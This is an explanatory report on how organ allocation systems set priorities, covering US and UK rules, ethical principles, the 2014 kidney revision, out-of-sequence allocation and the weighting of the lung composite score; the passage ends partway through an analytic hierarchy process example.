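# Teaching Allocation Systems Whom to Put First: Contested Ethical Priorities, Written Rules and Learned Judgement

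## What an allocation rule has to settle

Organ allocation means deciding which patient is offered the next donated organ. These decisions are necessary because there are too few organs. According to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026), about 100,000 people are on the US waiting list, most of them in need of a kidney, but there were just over 49,000 transplants in 2025. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) reports that 17 people die each day in the United States while waiting.

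An allocation rule is whatever determines the order in which people get offers. It needs priorities, which are reasons for placing one person ahead of another. People disagree about these, such as whether the sickest should go before those who would gain more, or the young before the old. Institutions have mostly answered such questions with explicit rules that anyone can read and work through. More recently, researchers have proposed that a computer system could learn the priorities, either from the judgements of doctors, patients or the public, or by being trained to produce the results those people want.

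### From donor to offer

When a hospital's transplant team in the United States decides that a patient needs a transplant, it registers them. When a donor becomes available, an organ procurement organisation, the body that arranges donation, enters the donor's blood type, body size and location into matching software built by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a federal contractor. According to UNOS's *How we match organs*, the software screens out every candidate who is incompatible with the donor because of blood type, height, weight or another medical factor, then ranks the rest. This ranking, known as a match run, applies to one organ only. UNOS's *Is it really a list?* describes the people waiting as a pool that the software searches afresh each time. Offers start at the top of the ranking, and each hospital's team has one hour to accept or decline before the organ is offered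 to the next patient. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose volunteer committees include doctors, patients and donor families, makes the policy that determines the order.

The British process is similar and allows 45 minutes for each offer, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs transplantation in the UK. But it has two allocation rules. *Your voice matters* (2025), from the patient charity British Liver Trust, explains that a national formula picks a named patient for most livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient.

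The ranking also does not always decide who gets the organ, because procurement organisations sometimes skip down the list. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, reports that this out-of-sequence allocation rose from about 1 percent in 2019 to about 18 percent in 2024. Early data presented to the board of the OPTN (2026) show that it has been falling since 2025.

Screening is largely a matter of physiology, while ranking also involves value judgements, although official descriptions can blur the two. UNOS states that only medical and logistical factors enter into matching, yet its list of factors for kidneys and lungs includes having been a living donor, which is a reason of gratitude or fairness. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) state more generally in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation.

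### The reasons for going first

Persad and colleagues sort the candidates for a priority into eight principles under four values, and give a verdict on each.

| Value | Principle | Who goes first | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating people equally | Lottery | Whoever wins a random draw | Include |
| | First come, first served | Whoever has waited longest | Exclude |
| Favouring the worst off | Sickest first | Whoever has the worst outlook without treatment | Exclude |
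| | Youngest first | Whoever has had the fewest years | Include |
| Maximising total benefit | Most lives saved | The larger group | Include |
| | Prognosis, or life-years | Whoever yields the most years of life | Include |
| Social usefulness | Instrumental value | People whom others need, such as vaccine makers | Only in some public health emergencies |
| | Reciprocity | People who made a sacrifice, such as past organ donors | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

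The verdicts depend on whether a principle is insufficient or flawed. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters, and a rule can repair that by combining it with other principles. A lottery, for example, respects everyone's equal claim and is hard to corrupt, but it gives the same chance to a patient who would gain 40 years as to one who would gain four months. A flawed principle counts something that should not count, and combining it with others does not remove the flaw. Their example is waiting time, which favours people who hear about treatment early, travel easily or can afford to register at several hospitals.

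Persad and colleagues' rejection of sickest first is more contentious. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other scholars dispute their positions in many ways, and practice mostly goes against them. According to the British Liver Trust, most national liver schemes put the sickest first. This practice reflects the urge to rescue someone about to die and a reasonable guess that the sickest are the worst off overall. Persad and colleagues reply that passing over a patient whose liver disease is progressing slowly makes sense if another liver will be available once she is as ill as today's emergency, but that under permanent shortage, giving her that later liver means someone else goes without. This seems right, but it does not make urgency irrelevant, because a person who will die soon without the organ also tends, other things being equal, to gain more from it.

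The argument for giving priority to the young is that someone who dies at 20 has had fewer years of life, which everybody wants. Applied strictly, this would send most organs to infants, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong. They would give the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40, because adolescents have plans under way and have received years of care and education that an early death would waste. They deny that this is age discrimination, arguing that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so a rule favouring youth treats people equally over their whole lives. That argument may not satisfy older patients who had no such rule to benefit from when they were young.

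"Worst off" can also mean disadvantaged. *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* reproduces a later list by Emanuel and Persad in which the corresponding value is mitigating disadvantage, including disadvantage by income or race.

For Bunnik, equal treatment is a constraint on organ allocation that rules out ranking patients by sex, ethnicity or wealth. She also rejects social usefulness as a criterion, because people have equal moral worth. That leaves two competing principles, favouring the worst off and maximising total benefit, and she urges policy makers to state how much weight each one gets.

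Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live 10 years each. Saving the 20-year-old preserves 60 years of life rather than 30, but saves one person rather than three. They call the answer unclear. Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines youth, prognosis, number of lives and a lottery, and adds usefulness in emergencies. They describe it as a framework and expressly not an algorithm, so anyone programming a match run still needs numerical weights for these factors.

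### One liver, two patients

The designers of the UK liver scheme considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust sets out for patients. A scheme based on need gives priority to the person most likely to die without a transplant. One based on utility gives priority to the person who will live longest after a transplant, and one based on benefit gives priority to the person who will gain the most life from it. NHSBT defines benefit as expected survival with the particular liver on offer minus expected survival without a transplant.

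Suppose one liver suits two patients, and suppose the forecasts are exact.

| | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient B | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Ranking by need puts A first, because A has one year left without a transplant and B has four. Ranking by utility puts B first, because B would live 12 years with the liver and A would live 6. Ranking by benefit also puts B first, because the transplant would add 8 years to B's life and 5 to A's. Adding up the years both patients would live gives the same answer as benefit, since the total is 6 + 4 = 10 years if A gets the liver and 12 + 1 = 13 if B does.

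If B would instead live 8 years without a transplant, B's gain falls to 4 years while A's stays at 5, so ranking by benefit now puts A first. Ranking by utility still puts B first, because survival after the operation hasn't changed. The two patients would live a combined 14 years if A gets the liver and 13 if B does.

British Liver Trust calls benefit a mix of the other two goals. That accurately describes what goes into it but can suggest a compromise, and there is none in the first version of the example, where A, the sicker patient, loses outright. The charity lists this risk among the drawbacks of benefit, warning that the sickest may miss out and so face a higher chance of dying on the list.

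The UK adopted benefit as its basis for allocation in 2018 and has since reopened that choice. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, responded to a draft review of the scheme in September 2025. Its response, *NLOS*, backs a draft recommendation that a needs-based score should count quality of life, because risk of death alone misses much of what the charity's members endure. The meaning of "need" is therefore also open to dispute. NHSBT's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the review is complete and that implementation comes next.

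### Forecasts and priorities

Every number in the example was a forecast of how long someone would live. The forecasts were perfect and the three goals still conflicted, so better data would not have settled the choice between A and B. The goals conflicted because they are priorities, which determine how much a given fact should count.

Later events can also show that a forecast was wrong, though only in part, because we never learn how long a patient who receives the liver would have lived without it. But no follow-up study can show that urgency deserved more weight, so a model that forecasts survival for the rule can be excellent even if few people would accept the ranking built on it.

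In practice the line is easy to miss, because priorities are often built into what look like technical settings, such as the time horizon. The Transplant Benefit Score, the formula behind the UK scheme, counts survival over five years only. Under a five-year limit, A in the original example goes from 1 year to 5 and gains 4, while B goes from 4 years to 5 and gains 1. The liver now goes to A, although every forecast is unchanged. Both patients would live past five years with a transplant, so the score, though named for benefit, ranks them entirely by who would die sooner without one, which is the goal of need.

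The unit of measurement is another such setting. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year of impaired health as less than a full year. Persad and colleagues cite a British measure that rates life with moderately impaired mobility at 0.85 of perfect health, so ten such years count as eight and a half healthy years. They object that someone used to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anybody else does. The 0.85 factor would look like an ordinary technical input, but it would lower disabled patients' priority.

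### Four ways to supply the priorities

The oldest method is a set of ranked categories. Everyone in a higher category comes before everyone in a lower one, however small the difference between two people near the border. The National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies* describes the American system for hearts, which since 2018 has sorted adults into six levels of urgency, based mainly on their treatments and devices. Categories are easy to follow, but they give doctors an incentive to move patients into higher ones. Use of one qualifying device, the intra-aortic balloon pump, rose from 3.86 to 8.84 percent after the 2018 change.

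A points score allows trade-offs. It rates each patient on several considerations, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a large advantage in expected survival can outweigh a small disadvantage in urgency. A committee chooses the weights and can change them. HRSA (2026), the US agency that oversees the OPTN, announced that the network's board had altered the weights in the Lung Composite Allocation Score in spring 2026 to cut the distance that donor lungs travel. Many rules combine ranked categories with a points score. The UK liver policy places super-urgent patients and several other groups in ranked categories, and uses its formula for the ordinary adult list below them.

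A formula with fitted weights may look the same, but the numbers come from a statistical model of people's judgements. Researchers show respondents many pairs like A and B and ask who should get the organ. If most choose A, the model assigns more weight to urgency. A committee can still read the weights and reject them.

A learned allocator takes all or most of its ranking from training. It may learn to imitate past decisions, or it may search for whatever ranking produces the results its designers asked for. There may be no list of weights to inspect. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They had the models choose between two kidney patients described by traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants, then trained models further on a small set of human choices.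 They used simplified dilemmas and were not proposing a clinical system.

### What "safely learned" means

In this report, an allocation system's priorities are "safely learned" if the system follows priorities that the people responsible for it would endorse and keeps to them in unusual cases, and if those people can check and correct it.

An allocation system can match past behaviour and still follow priorities that people would not endorse. A system trained on who actually received organs in 2024 would treat the out-of-sequence allocations as examples to copy, whether or not anyone could defend them. Older records have similar problems. Persad and colleagues describe doctors who kept old or very ill patients off lists that were supposedly first come, first served, which amounted to ranking by prognosis without admitting it. They also hold that a legitimate system must be open to public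 understanding, discussion and revision. By that standard, a developer's endorsement is not enough if the committees that answer for the rule and the patients who live under it have never seen its priorities in a form they could argue with.

Unusual cases matter because a system could rank every patient with a rare condition badly with little effect on its average agreement score. Such patients also supply few training examples. NHSBT's written policy states that its guidelines will not cover every patient and provides a separate route for exceptional cases, whereas a learned allocator will rank anyone unless its builders train it not to. Dickerson and colleagues found a related difficulty with contested cases. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, whose answers largely matched people's when the choice was clear but differed where people disagreed with each other. In one set of 14 choices,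 about 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with at most about 6 percent of any model's answers.

PSC Support's requests suggest how patients want to check and correct an allocation rule. The charity asked for a tool that lets patients work out their own score, and an appeals process for those who think their ranking is wrong. It was writing about a published formula, not a learned allocator, and complained that NHSBT had left agreed adjustments to the scheme unimplemented for more than five years.

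## How institutions write and approve explicit priority rules

In the United States, an organ allocation rule must comply with a statute and a federal regulation, go through public comment and win a vote of the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) before it takes effect. This process produces a rule and a record of who objected and how the committee replied, though people may still disagree about urgency or age.

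### What the law requires

Congress created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) in the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which also banned the sale of organs. The Act called for a private nonprofit organisation to run the network under a federal contract, as Smith, Biggins and colleagues explain in *Kidney, Pancreas and Liver Allocation and Distribution in the United States* (2012). The Act required the network to help distribute organs "equitably" but did not define the word.

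The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added detail in a regulation called the Final Rule. When HHS first issued it, in the Federal Register (1998), officials complained that allocation still heavily favoured local use over sending organs across wider areas to the patients with the greatest medical need. According to the National Academies, the ensuing controversy led Congress to request an outside study. HHS published an amended version in 1999.

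The current version, *Allocation of organs* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network to rank patients from most to least medically urgent, using objective and measurable medical criteria as far as possible. Its policies must also be designed to make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants and promote access. They may not be based on where a patient lives or is registered, except as far as those other aims require.

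Ranking by urgency can conflict with making the best use of organs, as it did for patients A and B, and the regulation gives no weights for settling the conflict. It also makes a large exception by letting the OPTN take into account that life-sustaining technology allows other ways of setting priorities. Dialysis can keep people with failed kidneys alive for years, and the kidney points score that Smith and colleagues describe gave no points for urgency in regional or national allocation. The same regulation therefore covers a liver rule that puts the sickest first and a kidney rule that ranks mostly by waiting time.

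The regulation is stricter about evidence. The OPTN must project how much any proposed change would improve on the current policy, and HHS can require computer simulations. The OPTN must also consider protecting people already on the waiting list from being disadvantaged by a new rule, and it must review its policies periodically.

The OPTN's statement of values, *Ethical Principles in the Allocation of Human Organs*, lists utility (the net medical benefit to all transplant patients as a group), justice (a fair distribution of benefits and burdens) and respect for persons, which includes a patient's right to refuse an organ. It gives utility and justice equal consideration and rules out judging patients by their social worth. Because "equal consideration" is not a numerical weight, supporters of two quite different rules can both claim to have given it.

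### From committee draft to board vote

A volunteer committee for the relevant organ drafts the rule. Analysts at the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a federal contractor, can then simulate it. They take real donors and candidates from past years, rank the candidates again under the draft rule, and use past acceptance decisions to estimate who would receive each organ. The simulation estimates how many people in each group would get a transplant or die waiting. Its main weakness is that it assumes hospitals will keep registering patients and accepting organs as before, when a new rule can change both.

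Proposed rules then go out for public comment, as did a recent proposal on donors who can give several organs. The policy in force at the time set no standard order across the separate match runs for each organ, so a patient who needed two organs could receive a kidney ahead of a child who needed only a kidney. OPTN's *Establish a Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy 2025* (2025) proposed seven tables that set this order and moved some children, urgent patients and hard-to-match patients ahead of patients who needed some multi-organ combinations. At the Region 4 meeting, 18 attendees supported the proposal, three opposed it and two were neutral.

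The written comments revealed more than the tallies. Rady Children's Hospital objected that the draft still put too many adults who need a kidney and a pancreas ahead of children, for whom each month on dialysis can do lasting harm. Steven Potter objected that the draft put children ahead of nearly all kidney-pancreas candidates, who die at high rates while waiting, and predicted that good pancreases would go to waste. The two wanted to move the same row of the table in opposite directions. Simulation could test Potter's prediction, but it could not settle how many wasted pancreases would be acceptable to spare a child extra months on dialysis. Still, because the order was written down and not just kept in coordinators' heads, the committee knew exactly what the dispute was about.

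The committee answers the comments, revises the draft and sends it to the board. *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (Castro, 2019) is a briefing paper for a plan to drop the old local boundaries for allocating kidneys. It has about 13 pages on the comments and the committee's replies, and about two on monitoring the rule afterwards.

Monitoring sometimes works. Smith and colleagues describe how the OPTN gave children extra points for kidneys after an advisory committee formed in 1993 documented the harm that dialysis does to growth and development. In 1998 reviewers found that children were still getting too few transplants, so the OPTN set target times, such as six months for the youngest. The targets failed too, because doctors turned down kidneys that they thought would not last. In 2005 the OPTN addressed that concern by giving children priority over most adults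 for kidneys from donors under 35. The whole process took 12 years, and each correction depended on someone counting transplants and being willing to call the number unacceptable.

### The kidney revision

The kidney points score before 2014 was easy to read. A candidate earned one point for each full year of waiting, up to two for a close tissue match, and four for having antibodies against at least 80 percent of donors, so being very hard to match counted as much as four years on the list.

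But the score did not reflect how long the kidney was likely to work or the patient to live. A kidney that could work for decades might go to someone with a few years to live, while a young patient might get one that soon failed and need another transplant. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022), the main history of the revision, follows the OPTN's attempt to fix this, from the mid-2000s to 2014.

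The first plan, which the kidney committee presented at a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, relied on a measure called life years from transplant. It estimated how much longer a patient would live with a kidney than on dialysis, counting each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant. For example, a 30-year-old who would live 15 years on dialysis and 35 with a kidney that never fails gains 35 − (0.8 × 15) = 23 years. A 60-year-old who would live 5 years on dialysis and 12 with the kidney gains 12 − (0.8 × 5) = 8. Without the discount for dialysis, the gains would be 20 and 7, so the quality-of-life adjustment widens the younger patient's lead from 13 years to 15, even though it applies the same discount to both patients.

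The committee later added time on dialysis to the formula and gave it more weight for lower-quality kidneys, but this did not win over the critics. Robinson recounts that people opposed the plan because it would move kidneys away from older patients. Some also doubted that the survival forecasts were good enough to rank individuals, and the formula was too complicated for most patients to check.

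In February 2011 the committee released a simpler concept for comment. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest, identified using a new Kidney Donor Profile Index, would go first to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival. For the remaining kidneys, candidates within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. Supporters of age matching argued that a young kidney in an old recipient often outlives the person. Critics objected that a healthy 60-year-old would have lower priority for every kidney from a donor under 45, purely because of age. The committee dropped age matching after federal civil rights officials warned that it could breach the Age Discrimination Act of 1975.

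The compromise kept the matching of the top fifths. The board approved it in June 2013, and the OPTN put it into effect in December 2014. The OPTN still allocated most other kidneys largely by waiting time, but now counted that time from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital registered the patient much later. This partly met Persad and colleagues' objection that waiting time rewards early registration. Very hard-to-match patients received much higher priority. The OPTN's simulations predicted about 8,380 extra years of life annually, fewer than a rule designed to maximise life-years could have achieved.

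Age did not disappear from the rule. The estimate of a candidate's survival uses four facts: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. For someone on dialysis who has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the OPTN's formula is

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1),

where the age term is zero for anyone under 25 and a lower score is better. After two years of dialysis, a 35-year-old scores 0.82 and a 56-year-old scores 1.80. Extra terms for diabetes raise the 35-year-old's score to 1.82. Diabetes at 35 therefore costs a patient about as much as being 21 years older.

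The law treats using age as one predictor of survival differently from using it as a test by itself. The difference may seem small to an older patient who never qualifies for the best kidneys. The National Academies add that few patients with diabetes meet the criteria for these kidneys, and that diabetes is especially common among Black and Hispanic patients.

### Can a fair procedure justify a disputed rule?

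The 2014 kidney allocation rules satisfied neither people who wanted kidneys to produce the most years of life nor people who thought expected survival should not count at all. The best-known account of why both groups should accept the result is "accountability for reasonableness", which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set out at length in *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002). They were writing mainly about health insurers that refuse to pay for treatments.

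Daniels and Sabin start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to ration care, and that the principles they share are too general to settle particular cases. Almost everyone agrees that both need and benefit matter, for example, but a committee can't tell from this how much benefit outweighs how much need. Patients can't wait for agreement, so someone has to decide, and people who lose can still have good reason to accept the decision if the process was fair. Daniels and Sabin give four conditions for a fair process.

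| Condition | What it demands | In US organ allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone | The OPTN posts proposals, comments and replies |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that fair-minded people accept as bearing on how to meet health needs with limited resources | The Final Rule calls for sound medical judgement and bars most use of residence |
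| Revision and appeals | People can challenge decisions, and institutions change them in light of new evidence | Periodic review, plus exceptions for individual patients |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold | HHS oversight of the OPTN |

The kidney revision fits this account fairly well. The committee published its reasons and withdrew two plans after people attacked them. I would not infer that the final rule was right, and the theory does not require it to be. The theory gives a patient who disagrees with the rule a reason to go along with it while trying to change it.

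One objection is that the process is slow. The kidney revision took about a decade, and people died on the waiting list throughout. A commenter on the multi-organ proposal pointed out that the need for it was clear in 2019, six years before the OPTN put it out for comment. But moving quickly can also cause problems. According to a letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups, the board advanced new lung weights in November 2025 despite the unanimous opposition of its own lung committee and without clear public communication.

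Influence is also unequal, because commenting on a proposal takes time, knowledge and a habit of following OPTN business, which hospitals and professional societies have and most patients don't. People whom no hospital registers have the least say, and the rule does not rank them at all. The Markup's *Poorer States Suffer Under New Organ Donation Rules* (2023) reported that adult liver transplants in Alabama fell 44 percent, to 72, after the OPTN began sharing livers over wider areas, although Alabama's death rate from liver disease is twice New York's. That drop does not prove that Alabama had too little influence, because a rule that sends livers to the sickest registered patients will take them from some places. But if sick people in Alabama are less likely to reach a waiting list, the rule undercounts need there, and the people who could best point this out are not part of the discussion.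 Gibson, Martin and Singer proposed a fifth condition in *Priority setting in hospitals* (2005), that institutions actively reduce differences in power among participants.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that bargaining can produce rules with no principle behind them. The kidney rule allocates the top 20 percent of kidneys by expected survival, but neither side's principle explains why the figure is 20 rather than 10 or 40. Maximising life-years would mean using expected survival for every kidney, while someone who thinks it irrelevant would not use it at all. Daniels and Sabin can reply that each side's reasons were relevant and that some number had to be chosen. That seems a good enough reason to accept the rule, but it is much less help in extending it to a case the committee never discussed, because nobody can work out what a compromise implies as they could with a principle.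 A developer who trained a system on the rule's results would have the same problem, and the system would still decide such cases in some way.

### Do organisations follow the approved order?

In 2024, approved rules often did not decide who got an organ. U.S. Digital Corps' *Conducting data-driven oversight to improve efficiency and fairness* counts more than 9,000 organs that procurement organisations allocated out of sequence that year. According to a New York Times investigation carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), one kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list than the patient who should have had it.

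The most detailed figures are for kidneys. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports 328 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6 percent of that year's transplants from deceased donors. The median place on the list at which organisations began skipping people moved from 466th in 2020 to 29th in 2024.

The usual defence of placing kidneys out of sequence is that nobody wants them and that going down the list one by one would waste them. To test this, Yu and colleagues looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney placed in order and the other out of sequence.

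| Recipient | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |

The patients who gained from the skipping had waited less and were better insured. Patients and transplanted kidneys survived about equally well on both routes, which suggests that the second kidney was usually not a bad one. The paired kidneys differed slightly, since 58 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, whose shorter vein can make surgery harder. The comparison also leaves out donors whose kidneys both went out of sequence, and the defence of skipping may be stronger in those cases. An earlier analysis, *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival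 and Policy*, found that kidneys placed by these faster routes came from somewhat older and less healthy donors, but only 7 percent were in the lowest-quality group.

*The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* reports that researchers attribute the rise to two changes that came at about the same time. One was the distance-based kidney rule that Castro's briefing paper had presented to the board. The other was a new set of federal performance measures, which put pressure on procurement organisations to get more organs transplanted. The American Society of Nephrology (ASN) notes that some hospitals turn down imperfect kidneys to protect their success rates. A procurement organisation that needs to place a kidney quickly therefore has an obvious reason to call a hospital that usually accepts them.

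HHS also rejects the legal justification. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* quotes the view of HHS's lawyers that the regulation's exception for organs about to go to waste applies to transplant hospitals and gives procurement organisations no authority to skip people. The OPTN adds that the share of organs going unused rose as skipping became more common. This is limited evidence against skipping, because organisations that recover more organs from marginal donors would probably see both figures rise, and some of the skipping may still have saved organs. It does count against any claim that skipping solved the problem of waste.

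The official response began in earnest on February 21, 2025, when the HHS Secretary directed the OPTN to write a plan for clarifying its policies and bringing members into compliance. OPTN (2025) sets out that plan. HRSA halted related work on new points scores until the problem was fixed, and in August it published a dashboard of out-of-sequence rates. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) lists compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations and three draft proposals: a definition of an "offer", a fast route for hard-to-place kidneys, and measures to improve compliance.

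The fast route would make some practices that now violate the rule part of it. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a paper on kidney allocation, favours a version in which older kidneys go quickly to older patients nearby. This revives the idea of age matching, which the committee gave up after 2011, but now partly as a remedy for skipping.

He, Thomas and Reed (2026) found in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* that out-of-sequence kidney allocation fell from 20.2 percent in the year ending in October 2024 to 16.8 percent the following year. The rate for all organs fell to about 9 percent, roughly half its 2024 level, according to a New York Times report quoted by aritang in *Good news for the weekend?*, a post on a personal blog.

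These figures may be unreliable because they depend on codes that the procurement organisations enter themselves. In a letter to the OPTN, HRSA (2025) described "open offers", in which a hospital accepts a kidney or other organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no". Training a system on those records would teach it that patients had refused organs which their doctors had accepted for them.

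Enforcement, the fourth of Daniels and Sabin's conditions, has been the weakest. HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) describes a planned regulation that would let the HHS Secretary directly enforce specific critical OPTN policies for the first time. The American Society of Transplantation told its members that month that HRSA had released the proposal (AST, 2026).

### What vetting detects and what it misses

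Vetting is good at finding disputes that people can foresee from the text of a rule. Older patients could tell how age matching would affect them, and the children's hospital could find its patients' row in the table. Simulation can also reveal effects that the text doesn't show, such as more deaths in one blood group, if someone thinks to report results for that group.

Simulation is much worse at predicting how people will respond. The skipping of kidney patients rose sharply after the 2021 rule change, much as balloon pump use did after the 2018 heart rule. A simulation that holds behaviour fixed cannot show either response. Institutions can catch such responses only by monitoring what happens after adoption, and by deciding beforehand what would count as a failure.

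Reviewers can also approve a sound rule without checking the data it runs on. The National Academies cite a finding that 14 to 20 percent of deceased-donor kidneys transplanted from 2008 through 2015 had first been offered to at least one candidate who was already dead. Many hospitals used a formula for kidney function that gave Black patients a healthier reading than other patients with the same blood test result. Patients not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time only once their kidney function is low enough, so the formula delayed that start for some Black patients. The OPTN barred the practice in 2022, nearly eight years after the revised kidney rule took effect.

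Institutions sometimes leave a visible problem in a rule for years. The Kidney Donor Profile Index included the donor's race, and rated a Black donor's kidney as likely to fail sooner than an otherwise identical one. Smith and colleagues listed race among the index's ingredients in 2012, but the OPTN removed it only in October 2024, together with a penalty for hepatitis C. According to He and colleagues, the number of Black donors' kidneys rated in the top fifth for quality then rose by 144 percent, and the share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 66.9 to 71.5 percent, although other regulatory changes in the same period may have contributed. The race term had survived vetting for a decade, but the OPTN could remove it without rebuilding the rest of the rule because it was a single term in a published formula.

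## Turning priorities into a weighted score

The Lung Composite Allocation Score is a points score with public weights. It has ranked lung transplant candidates in the United States since March 9, 2023, according to Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) surveyed patients and professionals before choosing the weights, then changed them in 2025 without asking the public first. Detailed records of both decisions show how a committee turns priorities into weights.

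### Why distance zones gave way to points

The old lung rule sorted candidates first by distance from the donor. Lease, who chaired the OPTN's lung committee at the time, described the zones in *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021). From November 2017, the first offers went to hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor (about 290 miles), then to those within 500, 1,000 and 1,500. Within each zone, an older formula, the Lung Allocation Score, ranked candidates by urgency and expected survival.

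So, other things being equal, a patient close to death 251 nautical miles from the donor hospital came after a fairly stable patient 249 nautical miles away, although two miles make no practical difference to a lung. Widening the circle would only have moved the problem to patients on either side of the new line.

The zones also gave distance a lot of influence. OPTN (2020) reports an estimate that the old rule's rankings implied a weight of 81 percent for distance and 4 percent for the candidate's age. No committee had chosen those numbers, because the old rule had no explicit weights for distance or age. Farr (2022), a transplant physician on the OPTN's board, described the new approach as looking at all of a candidate's characteristics together and needing no classifications.

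With each rating running from 0 to 1, the formula for a points score is

score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + (weight₂ × rating₂) + … + (weightₙ × ratingₙ).

The lung weights add up to 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

| Consideration | What earns points | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
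|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Short expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | Long expected survival with a transplant, over five years | 25 | 23.61 |
| Candidate biology | A blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 of the original 25 points) or a past living donor (5) | 25 | 23.61 |
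| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

The scales that produce the ratings involve value judgements too. Under the 2023 weights, a candidate expected to live *d* days of the next year without a transplant gets

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

points for waiting-list survival. Someone expected to live the whole year gets 0, someone expected to live half of it gets 4.2, and someone about to die gets nearly 25. Falling from 60 expected days to 30 adds 4.6 points, while falling from 330 to 300 adds 0.4, so the same 30 days count about eleven times as much for the sicker patient. Post-transplant survival uses a straight line, with 5 points for each expected year up to five. The drop from 60 days to 30 therefore outweighs about 11 months of extra life after a transplant, and the drop from 330 to 300 outweighs about one month. Anyone who read only the weights would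 see an even split between urgency and survival and miss all of this.

The score also keeps one sharp boundary, at age 18. A candidate who registers before turning 18 gets all 20 points for age, which count as much as four expected years of life after a transplant, and a candidate who registers at 18 gets none. At a committee meeting in October 2020, one member asked how a hospital could justify giving a lung to a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old who was close to death. Another replied that this would be uncommon, since a 17-year-old would more often be competing with much older adults. That is a reasonable defence of the rule on average, but it doesn't resolve the case the first member raised.

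### From comparisons to weights

The committee turned opinions into weights using the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare the considerations two at a time and judge which matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The lung exercise had six considerations and therefore 15 pairs.

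Three considerations are enough to show the method. Suppose a participant judges urgency to be 3 times as important as post-transplant survival, survival 3 times as important as placement efficiency, and urgency 5 times as important as placement efficiency. Each number in the table shows how many times as important the row's consideration is as the column's.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
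|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Efficiency | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

Each weight is the cube root of the product of the three entries in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots. For urgency, the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5 is 2.47, so the weight is 2.47 / 3.87, or 0.64. Saaty's own calculation uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same weights when there are only three considerations.

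These answers don't quite fit together. If urgency matters three times as much as survival, and survival three times as much as efficiency, then urgency should matter nine times as much as efficiency, not five. To measure the mismatch, multiply each entry in the urgency row by the weight for its column and add up the results:

(1 × 0.637) + (3 × 0.258) + (5 × 0.105) = 1.94.

With three considerations, perfectly consistent answers would make this exactly 3 times the urgency weight. Here it is 3.04 times. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 gives 0.019. Dividing that by 0.58, the average for random answers, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. Under Saaty's rule of thumb, ratios up to 0.10 are acceptable.

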